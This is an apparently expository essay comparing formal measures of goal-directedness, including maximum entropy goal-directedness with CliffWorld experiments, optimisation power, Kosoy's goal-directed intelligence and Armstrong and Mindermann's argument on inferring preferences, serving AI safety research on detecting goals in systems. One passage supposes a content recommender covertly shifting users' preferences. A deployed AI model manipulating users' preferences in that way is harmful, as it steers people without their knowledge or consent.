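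At the peak, both policies earn the same average utility, so for a known utility function, the only feature of a policy that affects MEG is its average utility. Suppose a mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60 percent of the time when it is on the right. It succeeds 80 percent of the time overall, so it also scores 0.19, although someone who noticed the asymmetry could improve on random prediction by 0.36 nats per decision. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also worked on MEG, makes a related objection, that such measures often equate goal-directedness with performance and ignore differences in capability.

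Often nobody knows what goal a system might have. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects that a content recommender is influencing users' preferences but isn't sure in which direction. In such cases, MEG is the highest score for any utility function in a hypothesis class. The class can also contain every possible utility function of some chosen *target variables*. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three goals are worth considering: getting it, avoiding it and not caring.

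For larger classes, a second algorithm represents the utility function with a neural network and adjusts the network along with β. When β is positive, each step tends to raise the utility of states the observed agent visits more often than the model agent does, and to lower the utility of states the observed agent visits less often. The search can stop at a local maximum, so it only gives a lower bound on MEG.

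### Scale, bounds and influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties they think any such measure should have. The first is that MEG stays the same if we add a constant to a utility function or multiply it by any number except zero. This makes sense because a utility function that gives ten points for cheese describes the same goal as one that gives one point.

*Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, the method that MEG adapts, lacks this property. It fits weights to a list of features, so the utility function it finds is always a weighted sum. Researchers often put other utility functions into its formula. This in effect fixes β at 1, so the result depends on the scale of the utilities. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log probability is −0.13 if the utilities are 1 and −1, but −0.018 if they are 2 and −2. For the 80 percent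 mouse, the same doubling lowers the average to −0.82, which is worse than the −0.69 from guessing. MEG avoids this problem because β can halve when the utilities double, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

Second, MEG lies between zero and ln A per decision. It cannot be negative because Π_U always contains the uniform policy. A random policy scores zero, and a policy scores the maximum if it is the only optimal policy for the utility function (or the only worst one). An agent with two equally good routes scores less because a random policy is more likely to take a good one. Longer tasks have higher maximum scores because evidence builds up over more decisions, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths aren't comparable.

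Third, a system always scores zero for a utility function whose value its actions cannot affect, because every policy then earns the same average utility. The most random policy that earns it is the uniform one, which predicts the system's actions no better than a uniform guess.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about goals that are only means to an end. If variables S carry all of the influence of the agent's decisions on the target variables T, MEG for S is at least as high as MEG for T. Their proof gives each value of S the average utility that follows from it. Every policy has the same expected utility under this new function as under the old one, so the nearer goal predicts any behaviour that the distant goal predicts. They call the nearer goals *pseudo-terminal*. An agent that aims at something next week must look at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world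 tomorrow, so an evaluator doesn't have to wait a week for evidence.

The condition on S is quite demanding. An agent saving for a house might not look goal-directed towards its bank balance, because it could keep some of its savings elsewhere.

### Tests beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes it one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. It earns 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-utility score, a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units gives each state a utility.

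The first experiment used agents that choose the best action with probability 1 − ε and a random one otherwise. The scores for five of the nine error rates were:

| Error rate ε | Score for the environment's reward (nats) | Score for the best utility function found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

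Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should. (The slight rise in the first column at 0.9 may mean that an agent slipping this often beside a cliff does worse than random, which MEG also counts.)

The gap between the columns is more surprising. All of these agents are noisy versions of one that is optimal for the environment's reward, but at an error rate of 0.1 some other utility function saves more than ten times as many nats as that reward does. Since the known-utility score depends only on average reward, a score of 2.4 means that a policy only 2.4 nats less random than guessing, over a whole episode, would earn as much as this agent. A likely reason is that slips onto the cliff cancel most of the reward without making the agent's route much harder to predict. A utility function with a smaller penalty for the cliff could then fit the route better. MEG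 with a known goal can therefore be very low for a system that has that goal but makes occasional mistakes.

In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used optimal agents and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four along the top row and the right-hand column.

| Length of goal region | Score for the actual goal (nats) | Score for the best utility function found (nats) |
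|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When more squares count as the goal, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach the goal. The score for the actual goal therefore falls by about half, though it rises slightly between three squares and four. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy by chance, so it predicts the agent's route more precisely than the actual goal does.

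In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. This should be impossible if the network can represent the environment's reward, because the unknown-utility score is defined as the highest score of any utility the network can represent. The search must have stopped before finding that highest score, which is consistent with the variation of 2.6 between runs around the mean of 34.3.

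### MEG as a measure of compression

In terms of the two-part code, MEG compares L(D|H) under the goal with the length of a list of the actions encoded without any model. It leaves out L(H), the length of the goal's own description. For the 80 percent mouse, the goal saves 0.28 bits per decision. If naming the goal takes 10 bits, as it would with 1,024 candidates, the total description becomes shorter only after 36 decisions. In CliffWorld, the best utility function at an error rate of 0.1 saves 26.1 nats, or about 38 bits, per episode. An arbitrary utility function over the grid consists of 40 numbers, which would take 40 bits even at one bit each, more than a single episode saves. Some other measures include a penalty for complex goals.

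MEG also adds no penalty for fitting the rationality parameter, β. It uses whichever value fits best after the fact, while Orseau and colleagues averaged over every possible error rate, so their measure included a penalty for not knowing the rate.

More importantly, MEG does not compare the goal with a mechanism. The reflex "turn towards the smell, four times out of five" gives every move of the 80 percent mouse the same probability as the goal does, so it saves the same 0.28 bits. For the lopsided mouse, a reflex with a separate probability for each side saves 0.51 bits, more than the goal does. For the mouse that always turns right, the goal of getting cheese saves nothing, while the reflex "turn right" saves a full bit. A high score shows that the behaviour is far from random in a way that serves the goal, but it is not evidence that the goal describes the behaviour better than a mechanism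 would.

Calculating MEG doesn't require choosing which devices to compare with the goal. This is an advantage, because the odds in the maze depended heavily on which devices Orseau and colleagues had allowed. But anyone who wants to know which description is better has to make that choice.

### Access, variables and new situations

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that recordings of a system's behaviour are not enough for their method. The algorithms also need the average utility of policies that the system doesn't follow, so an evaluator has to be able to run other policies in the same environment. They add that the calculation may be infeasible in large environments. Their experiments involved 40 squares and ran on a personal laptop.

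The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Suppose a robot fetches whichever of two objects its user names, and the user names each equally often. If the target is only the object fetched, the robot scores zero, since it fetches each object as often as a random robot would. If the target also includes the instruction, the robot gets the maximum score. The score also depends on how finely we divide the actions. If an observer distinguishes three ways of moving away from the cheese, the mouse has four options instead of two, and always going towards the cheese scores 1.39 nats instead of 0.69. Similarly, the length of a description depends on the reference machine, the language used to write it.

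At the extreme, the target can be the system's own actions. Any policy without randomness is then the only optimal policy for a utility function that rewards exactly those actions, so it gets the maximum score. For example, if a language model were scored against its own text, and it wrote 100 tokens without randomness from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would score 100 × ln 50,000, or 1,082 nats, whether it wrote a careful plan or repeated one word. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that this score would not be very insightful, and they instead measure goals over variables that exclude the actions, such as the states of a grid.

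The score can be misleadingly low if evaluators overlook the variable that a system's goal depends on. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the *evidence* of goal-directedness in a set of variables, and a low score doesn't prove that the system has no goal.

The evidence also comes only from situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores, for example if they differ only in a first move that takes them to different parts of the environment. A goal may predict behaviour well in one set of situations only because it correlates with the real goal there. In CliffWorld, rewarding all four goal squares and rewarding only the nearest ones would lead to different behaviour if something blocked the nearest squares, which never happens.

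One remedy would be to change the environment and see whether the goal still predicts the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues leave this to future work. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) take a similar approach in *Discovering Agents*, where they define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived theoretical bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its past behaviour, assuming that the agent relies on a model of the world. Such prediction is difficult partly because the agent's model may differ from the real environment, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes.

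### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on some awkward variants of the mouse example. In the first, the grid has no cheese, so no route is better than any other, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese optimally. They conclude that under the definition, without further qualification, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

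The zero-influence result answers this objection. If the mouse's moves can't affect whether it gets cheese, it scores zero whatever it does. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal, only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are right, but this is hardly a problem if MEG measures evidence, because nobody can learn whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it when its choices don't affect whether it gets any.

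The case shows a weakness in MEG that they don't discuss. MEG calculates utility in the real environment and doesn't represent the system's beliefs separately. A hungry mouse might search a grid without cheese very systematically because it believes there is some, but its search would score zero for the goal of getting cheese. The framework of McGregor and colleagues can handle such a mouse because it allows for mistaken beliefs.

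Their second case replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so its best behaviour and random behaviour are again the same. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the zero-influence result may already cover this. If staying put is the stone's only option, the upper bound is ln 1, which is also zero. But someone could list "stay", "left" and "right" as the stone's options, and specify where it would be after each. Staying would then be the only best action for the goal of remaining in place, and the stone would score the maximum, ln 3 per decision. Dennett's lectern would get the maximum score in the same way. To rule this out, we need to decide which actions are really open to a system, and we can't get that from the formula.

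In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard are unsure whether the zero-influence result still helps, because one can model the mouse's choices as leading to different states with the same utility. The proof still applies, since it only requires that every policy earn the same average utility. The mouse therefore scores zero for the goal of reaching the black hole. It could score above zero for a more detailed goal, such as reaching the black hole quickly, if some routes were shorter. The case supports their more general point that the result depends on how someone models the situation, but it is not a counterexample.

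Their objection about interacting agents is more serious. Two mice are after the same cheese, and each can smell it and observe what the other decides. If they decide at the same moment, each decision depends on the other. The causal graph then contains a loop, and the probabilities no longer split into one factor per variable, which MEG needs them to do. Even if one mouse moves first, the second needs to know how the first makes its decisions, because a mouse that heads away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. Game theorists can break some of these problems into smaller games and find an equilibrium for each, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence between agents makes goal-directedness intractable to model.

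This goes a bit too far. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, the loop disappears. An evaluator can also treat the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment and calculate MEG for the first mouse as usual, but the score then applies only to that opponent. A mouse that bluffs well might score high against a gullible rival and much lower against one that has learned to ignore bluffs, even though its goal is the same.

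## Charging for the complexity of the goal

MacDermott and colleagues choose variables that exclude a system's actions, which rules out goals that reward whatever the system does. Other researchers allow such goals but count the bits needed to state them, as the two-part code does.

### Goals that copy the policy

The table of reflexes with 24 contexts and four actions takes 48 bits. A utility function that rewards exactly these reflexes also has to specify the right action for every context, so it takes 48 bits too. Getting predictions from it also requires a planner, even if that is only "take the action that earns a point". If the planner takes ten bits, the intentional description takes 58 bits and the mechanical one 48. Both predict every action, so the intentional description has no gain in accuracy to offset its extra length.

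A set of beliefs can also encode a policy. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) combine a goal and a set of beliefs in a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment with a success signal attached. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. To fit a given policy, they choose an environment in which any departure from it leads to "doom", where success never comes. Suppose, for example, that the system has an even chance of success at every step until it first departs from the policy. It is certain to succeed eventually if it never departs, but has only a 7/8 chance if it departs after three steps. The original policy is therefore the only optimal one.

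This cannot work for a random policy. Such a policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well. McGregor and colleagues conclude that the policies which are uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment are exactly the deterministic ones. The result can fail if we only compare policies with limited memory. For example, a driver might have to take the second exit but be unable to remember whether she has passed the first. She is sure to fail if she always turns off or never does, but if she tosses a coin at each exit, she succeeds one time in four.

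Without such limits, being optimal for some goal implies only that a system's behaviour is not random. The second paper therefore questions whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in principle, as Orseau and colleagues attempt to do. This doubt is justified if the test is whether some goal fits, but it is weaker if the test is description length, because a belief in doom has to specify every action that avoids it, which takes about as many bits as the policy itself. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet rank the goals and beliefs that fit a system, and they suspect that the belief in doom would rarely if ever be a useful explanation.

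### Optimisation power in bits

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, looks at outcomes instead of actions. Rank all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them. Its *optimisation power* is then

log2 (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one).

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the system achieves the fourth best, its power is log2 (1,024/4), or 8 bits.

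This measure assumes that we know what the system prefers. If someone tosses a coin 30 times, we could suppose that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, which would give it 30 bits of power. Yudkowsky answers that a message about what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, should shorten our description of what happens. Here it doesn't, because specifying the sequence also takes 30 bits. He compares this to running a business, in which we spend evidence on the hypothesis that there is a mind and on inferring its preferences and power, and make a profit only if we gain more than that in prediction.

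Suppose a system produces one of 1,024 outcomes on each of ten occasions, and the outcome is always one of the same four. Listing the ten outcomes directly takes 100 bits. Naming an arbitrary set of four outcomes takes about 35 bits, and identifying which of the four occurred takes two bits per occasion, for a total of about 55. The saving is about 45 bits whether the description says that the system wants one of these four outcomes or only that it produces one of them.

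Yudkowsky's second condition for such cases is that no better description lets us avoid talking about optimisation. We don't need to suppose a coin wants to land heads if we can say that it always does. He thinks describing a system by its goals works better than describing its mechanism when we can disturb the system so much that we lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict where it will end up. He also says this depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind, like Dennett's Martians, could predict people as it would the moving parts of a machine.

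The measure is not a Bayes factor. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that it counts every outcome at least as good as the actual one, whereas Bayes' rule uses the probability of that exact outcome under each hypothesis. If any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

The number of bits also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares outcomes with a default distribution, such as the outcomes we would expect if nobody acted. If a ball would roll to the bottom of a valley 90 percent of the time by default, getting it there counts as only about 0.15 bits of optimisation (log2(1/0.9)).

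### Preferences in a world of cells

All these calculations assume we know which part of the world is the system. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) drops this assumption. Its world is a grid of cells that follows a fixed rule, like the Game of Life, and any pattern on a finite set of cells might have preferences. Oesterheld wants to add up the preferences of everything that exists, so he first needs a way to find them.

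He uses Bayes' theorem:

P(u | pattern) = P(pattern | u) · P(u) / P(pattern),

where u is a utility function over whole histories of the world. P(pattern | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked this pattern. P(u) is lower for utility functions that take longer to describe. The formula also lowers the probability of goals that are too easy to satisfy. Most physical objects increase entropy, for instance, so a chooser who wanted more entropy could have picked almost anything, and each particular pattern gets only a small share of the probability.

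Suppose nine cells can each be on or off, which makes 512 patterns. An indifferent chooser picks each pattern with probability 1/512. If four patterns serve some goal equally well and better than the rest, a rational chooser with that goal picks each of the four with probability 1/4. The goal therefore makes each of them 128 times as likely, a gain of 7 bits. If the goal takes 12 bits more to state than indifference does, indifference is still favoured by 5 bits, or 32 to 1. A goal that only one pattern satisfies can gain all 9 bits, but it takes about 9 bits to specify that pattern. In general, a pattern of n cells can gain a goal at most n bits, which is too little if the goal takes over n bits more to state than indifference does.

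Oesterheld accepts that both prior distributions are subjective and that the pattern has no true utility function to discover. To give the formula a meaning, he treats a pattern's goal as the goal of an imaginary entity that chose the pattern. But this reading gives a corkscrew the goal of opening bottles, since someone who wanted bottles open would choose a corkscrew. The formula also compares goals only with each other and with indifference, so it leaves out the possibility that the grid's rule explains the pattern more briefly.

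### Policies that take hard work

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed a measure that does have a place for mechanisms. Suppose that we draw policies at random and count how often they do at least as well as the observed policy π on a utility function U. Her probability for U is then

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[ U(π′) ≥ U(π) ],

where π′ is a randomly drawn policy and K(U) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of U, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In bits, the score of a goal is the rarity of doing so well, −log2 Pr[ U(π′) ≥ U(π) ], minus the length of the goal.

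The score depends heavily on how we draw the policies. Consider a system that turns right in all 24 contexts, and a goal that gives it a point for every right turn. If we draw policy tables uniformly, only one in 2^48 does as well, so the rarity is 48 bits. If the goal takes 10 bits to state, its score is 38 bits, even though the rule "turn right" describes the behaviour completely.

Kosoy's proposal therefore uses a *simplicity prior*, under which a policy whose shortest program is K bits long is drawn with probability roughly 2^(−K). If "turn right" also takes 10 bits, we draw it about once in 1,024 tries. Its rarity is then at most about 10 bits, so subtracting the goal's 10 bits leaves a score of at most about zero. A goal scores well only if it is shorter than the programs that would do equally well without it.

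But this creates a new problem, because any goal can be rewritten as a program. "Find the best policy for this goal and follow it" is a complete mechanical description, and it is longer than the goal and beliefs only by the length of a planner. We can also turn any program into a goal by rewarding whatever the program does. So if both classes contain everything computable and we count only length, the two descriptions can differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on the reference machine, however much behaviour we observe. The comparison in the maze could give odds of billions to one only because both of its classes were small.

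The problem arises because a program's length does not include its running time. Someone discussing a similar proposal gave round numbers for a chess program like AlphaZero. Recognising checkmate might take 100 bytes of code, training the network 50,000 bytes, and storing the trained network a billion. If running time is ignored, the complexity of the trained player is only 50,000 bytes, because a program of that length can train the network and then play.

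Kosoy's solution was to require that a policy do "hard work" to be optimal. She writes policies, environments and utility functions as programs that each produce a circuit, and measures their complexity C with five quantities:

- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which stands for the time needed to run it
- the space the circuit needs
- the time the program takes to produce the circuit
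- the space the program needs while doing so.

The last two correspond roughly to the resources needed to train the system, and the two before them to the resources needed to use it once trained. C is a weighted sum of all five, using the logarithms of the times so that searching through n-bit strings adds about as much to C as storing n bits.

A policy π then has a *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ which does at least as well as π has

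C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ0‖ζ) + g.

The term D(ζ0‖ζ) measures how far the beliefs ζ depart from a default distribution ζ0 that favours simple environments. It prevents anyone from encoding the policy in the beliefs by having the agent believe that any deviation from the policy leads to disaster.

Suppose a safe has a 40-bit combination, and the rule for checking whether a combination is correct takes 20 bits. A policy that stores the combination takes 40 bits. A policy that applies the rule to all 2^40 possibilities takes 60 bits, 20 for the rule and 40 for the running time. The minimum for opening the safe is therefore about 40 bits and the goal takes about 20, so g is about 20. If running time were not counted, the search policy would take little more than the 20 bits for the rule, and g would be close to zero.

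One objection was that we can build a reward function from any policy while adding almost no complexity, so every policy has a goal about as simple as itself. Kosoy replied that such a goal gives a g of about zero. A goal is evidence of intelligence only if it is much simpler than the policy.

She later found that the definition also works without a penalty for computation if the default beliefs are the *Solomonoff prior*, an average over all computable environments. No program can compute this average exactly, so "the best policy given these beliefs" is no longer a short program that anyone could run.

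Unlike the others, this measure seems to handle reflexes, trivial goals and beliefs in doom. But it is much harder to use, because no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general and the definition of g involves every policy that does as well as the observed one. Kosoy listed the difficulty of calculating g, even from a complete description of a policy, as an open problem.

### Larger mazes and dying wasps

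Michele Campolo suggested comparing goals and tables across environments of different sizes. A typical table with one entry per situation cannot be compressed, so it grows with the environment. In a maze with four directions, it takes 200 bits for 100 cells and 20,000 bits for 10,000 cells. The description of the goal of reaching the exit stays the same length, because the same short procedure finds the exit on any map. Campolo gives the map to both descriptions, so its length isn't counted. Similarly, a planner can use the rules of chess on a larger board, while a table would need an entry for every new position.

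This is a good way to offset the planner's fixed number of bits when the alternative is a table, but it does not help when the alternative is a short reflex. A policy of always taking action A is as short as any goal, in a maze of any size, and few people would call it goal-directed. Campolo agreed, and thought that what it lacks might be robustness, because such an agent does nothing to ensure that it can still take action A if something goes wrong. Another possibility was to exclude goals that concern only the agent's own output, much as MEG does.

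Morgan Rogers considered more broadly what makes a goal a good explanation, and settled on accuracy, power (how much it predicts) and simplicity. One way to measure accuracy is to compare the system's behaviour with the best behaviour for the goal. Another is to score the behaviour by how well it achieves the goal. Rogers's example is a wasp that flies into a syrup trap and dies. The best policy for getting syrup would avoid the trap, so the first method may miss that the wasp is after syrup, while the second could give it credit for the syrup it finds. Code length can also handle this case. If most of the wasp's movements are towards syrup, the goal shortens the description of its flight, and the fatal mistake adds only a few bits.

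Rogers also held that an explanation of behaviour can be good without matching the process that produces it. If a robot runs a long program and a shorter one would produce the same behaviour, the shorter one is the better explanation. Unlike Kosoy, Rogers left out the amount of calculation needed to make predictions, assuming it would be similar for all goals once their complexity had been accounted for. That may be reasonable when comparing goals with each other, but the amount of calculation can differ enormously between goals and mechanisms, as in Dennett's example of chess players in the Game of Life.

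### When the planner is unknown

So far, the planner has been the same for every goal. But people plan imperfectly, and we don't know exactly how they go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that we can't infer the planner along with the goal by looking for the simplest pair that fits a person's behaviour.

A planner p is any function from reward functions to policies, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Without further assumptions, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward is. Watching a person for longer therefore doesn't reveal their reward function, since even the complete policy would be compatible with all of them.

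Suppose that a chess player wants to win but overvalues her queen. All of the following pairs predict exactly the same moves:

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Tries to achieve the goal, but overvalues the queen | Winning |
| Tries to achieve the opposite of the goal, but overvalues the queen | Losing |
| Makes exactly these moves whatever the goal is | None |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for each of exactly these moves |
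| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Minus one point for each of exactly these moves |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs *degenerate*. The fourth row is the familiar goal that copies the policy.

Simplicity can't exclude the degenerate pairs. Suppose that the shortest program for the player's policy takes 1,000 bits. Applying the planner to the goal in any compatible pair gives the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. But we can also construct each degenerate pair from the policy by adding a few lines of code. If all of these steps together take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. The pair in the second row is about as long as the one in the first, because it only adds two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language *c-reasonable* if such conversions never add more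 than c bits. They need this condition because one could invent a language that gives the right pair a one-character name.

They also argue that for humans the right pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. The right pair has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large they are. The policy alone doesn't contain this information, and people disagree about it between and within cultures, and even with their own earlier answers. The claim about length is a conjecture, plausible for humans but less so for a simple artificial agent. If the shortest program for the agent's policy consists of a planner and a goal, that pair is as close to the minimum as the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity neither picks it out nor counts against it.

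People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They also conclude that nobody could learn these assumptions from observation alone. Kosoy was more hopeful, and conjectured that if a policy is intelligent enough, what is best must be nearly the same under all the goals that explain its intelligence. She later came to think her formal version was false, though a different version might still be true.

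We can compare goals with mechanisms as descriptions of behaviour without identifying the one true goal. For a chess player, "wants to win" and "wants to lose but does the opposite" are both intentional descriptions, and they predict the same moves. A Bayesian comparison adds their probabilities, so if they are equally long, counting both shortens the intentional description by only one bit. The player's moves can be strong evidence for a goal of some kind even if they cannot show which of the two it is.

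This reply does not work for the third row, which is a mechanical description under another name. If the intentional class includes every possible planner, it includes every mechanism with at most c extra bits, so the shortest intentional description can never be more than c bits longer than the shortest mechanical one, whatever the system does. We therefore have to limit the planners in advance, as Orseau and colleagues do by assuming that the agent takes a best action except for random errors. The goal in the fourth row is still allowed, but it takes about as many bits as the policy, so it has no advantage over the mechanism.

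With a limited set of planners, a systematic bias looks like a series of mistakes. We can still add the bias to the planner if we count the bits needed to describe it. If describing a chess player's fondness for her queen takes 30 bits and saves half a bit per move, including it makes the total description shorter after 60 moves.

The reply also applies only when we want to describe behaviour. A chess coach who thought the player wanted to lose would give her terrible advice. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with AI systems that act on people's behalf, and for those systems the difference between the first two rows matters a great deal.

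### Predicting behaviour in new settings

Even knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in untested situations. Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own causal model of the world. In the simplest case, we know the utility and the agent is *grounded*, meaning its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where we observe it. After we change the environment, the agent is *weakly predictable* if we can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if we can rule out all but one.

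In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure also affects whether patients recover, and 40 percent of patients have the better level. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each level. We now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone the better level. Two causal models fit everything we have seen. In the first, treatment 1 would help 80 percent of these patients and treatment 0 would help 20 percent. In the second, treatment 1 would help 40 percent and treatment 0 would help 80 percent. We know that the AI wants patients to recover and that its beliefs about the old patients are correct, but we can't tell which treatment it will choose for the new ones.

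The models can differ because both treatments work differently for different kinds of patient, and we don't know how the patients with worse blood pressure would respond if the drug changed it. Let z be the better level and Y = 1 a recovery. The agent's expected advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then at least

P₁(z, Y = 1) + P₀(z, Y = 0) − 1,

where the subscripts stand for the treatments. With the example's numbers this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1, or −0.4. The corresponding limit for treatment 0 is −0.8, so the advantage of treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and we can't rule out either treatment. If the better level had been more common, we might have been able to. For example, if 80 percent of all patients had the better level and recovered with treatment 1, and 30 percent had it and failed to recover with treatment 0, the advantage would be at least 0.1, and the agent would never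 choose treatment 0.

Penalising complexity may not help here. The two causal models in the example are each little more than a list of which of five kinds of patient recover under each treatment, so they are about equally long. The intentional description could be far shorter than any mechanical one and still not settle the decision.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the agent's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 (in total variation, a standard distance between probability distributions), the lower limits fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent's actual goal is something present in at least 90 percent of recoveries, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If we know of no connection between that goal and recovery, both limits fall to −1, which we would have known without any data. They also fall to −1 if the agent knows that the environment has changed but we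 don't know how it thinks the change works.

The limits get tighter if we can observe the agent in several environments, including ones where we have set some of the variables ourselves. In the medical example, the most useful patients to observe would be those whose blood pressure a drug has already changed.

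## Choosing the mechanical description to compare against

In the first worked example, a ten-bit goal described a system more briefly than a 48-bit table of reflexes until about the 104th action. Compared with another mechanism, the goal could have remained shorter for billions of actions, or never been shorter at all. We have to choose the mechanism before we can say whether the goal is shorter, and the candidates differ in length by a factor of billions.

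### What each mechanism costs

Suppose a system moves up, down, left or right through a grid of 100 cells, and we record 300 moves. Listing them takes 600 bits. The table shows the lengths of some mechanical descriptions, excluding any bits needed to correct their mistakes.

| Mechanical description | What it has to state | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | A move for each of 100 cells | 200 |
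| Short-memory model | A move for each combination of the last three moves | 128 |
| Finite-state machine | A move and a next state for each of 16 cases | 64 |
| Python program | About 4,000 characters at 8 bits each | 32,000 |
| Trained imitator | A million parameters at 32 bits each | 32 million |
| Weights of a large language model | 20 billion parameters at 32 bits each | 640 billion |

The entries in a lookup table can stand for cells or for complete histories. If they stand for complete histories, no entry comes up twice, and the table is just a list of the moves. Short-memory models avoid this by using only the recent past, as the maze devices with their 24 contexts did. But each move added to the memory multiplies the number of contexts by four. A memory of six moves gives 4,096 contexts, most of which would never come up in a record of 300 moves.

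A *finite-state machine* has a fixed number of internal states and a rule that gives an action and a next state for each combination of state and observation. A system that sweeps the grid row by row, first down and then back up, needs four states (going down or up, heading left or right) and two yes-or-no observations (whether a wall blocks the row, and whether one blocks the way to the next row). That makes 16 cases, each taking four bits to describe. The lookup table is three times as long and still makes mistakes, because the system leaves the end of a row downwards on one pass and upwards on the next. A goal such as "visit every cell" would also describe the system badly, since a great many routes visit every cell.

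A program can express any of the simpler mechanisms and more, but ordinary code is a wordy way to state 16 cases. The table leaves out circuit-level explanations of a network because researchers have not agreed on how to measure their length.

### Twenty billion parameters against 300 moves

Suppose that a language model with 20 billion parameters generated the 300 moves. The obvious mechanical description is the model itself. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) counts 32 bits per parameter for a network in the standard number format, so this model takes 640 billion bits. Halving the precision would still leave 320 billion.

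A goal that takes ten bits to name and predicts 95 percent of the moves needs about 120 bits in total, which is more than five billion times shorter than the weights. If the planner and the map took another million bits, the description would still be 640,000 times shorter.

Comparing the length of a goal-based description with that of the weights cannot show whether the system behaves as if it had a goal. Even the plain list of moves, which uses no model, takes 600 bits and is about a billion times shorter than the weights. If the moves had been completely random, a goal-based description that predicted them no better than guessing would still have been about a billion times shorter than the weights.

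The problem is that the weights determine what the model does on every possible input, including requests to translate a poem or repair a program, while the goal covers only 300 moves in a grid. If the record contained everything the model might write, the goal would shorten almost none of it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the model would have to write about 41 billion tokens before listing its output took as many bits as listing its weights.

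A fair comparison should count only the parts of the mechanical description needed to predict the recorded moves. We could search for a much smaller mechanism that gives the same moves, or train a network on the record and count its prediction errors as it learns.

### Prequential coding

*Prequential* is short for "predictive sequential". Prequential coding measures how well a learner compresses a sequence without ever listing the learner's parameters. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. Both know the situations x that the system faced, but only the sender knows its actions y. The sender encodes the first action using the untrained network's prediction. Both then train on that action, which leaves them with identical networks again, and the sender uses the new prediction to encode the second action. The total is

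L_preq = Σ_i −log2 p_(i−1)(y_i | x_i),

where p_(i−1) is the network after training on the first i − 1 actions. At the end the receiver has all the actions and can also rebuild the trained network, although nobody has sent a single weight. In practice, researchers retrain after blocks of data, because retraining after every item would take too long.

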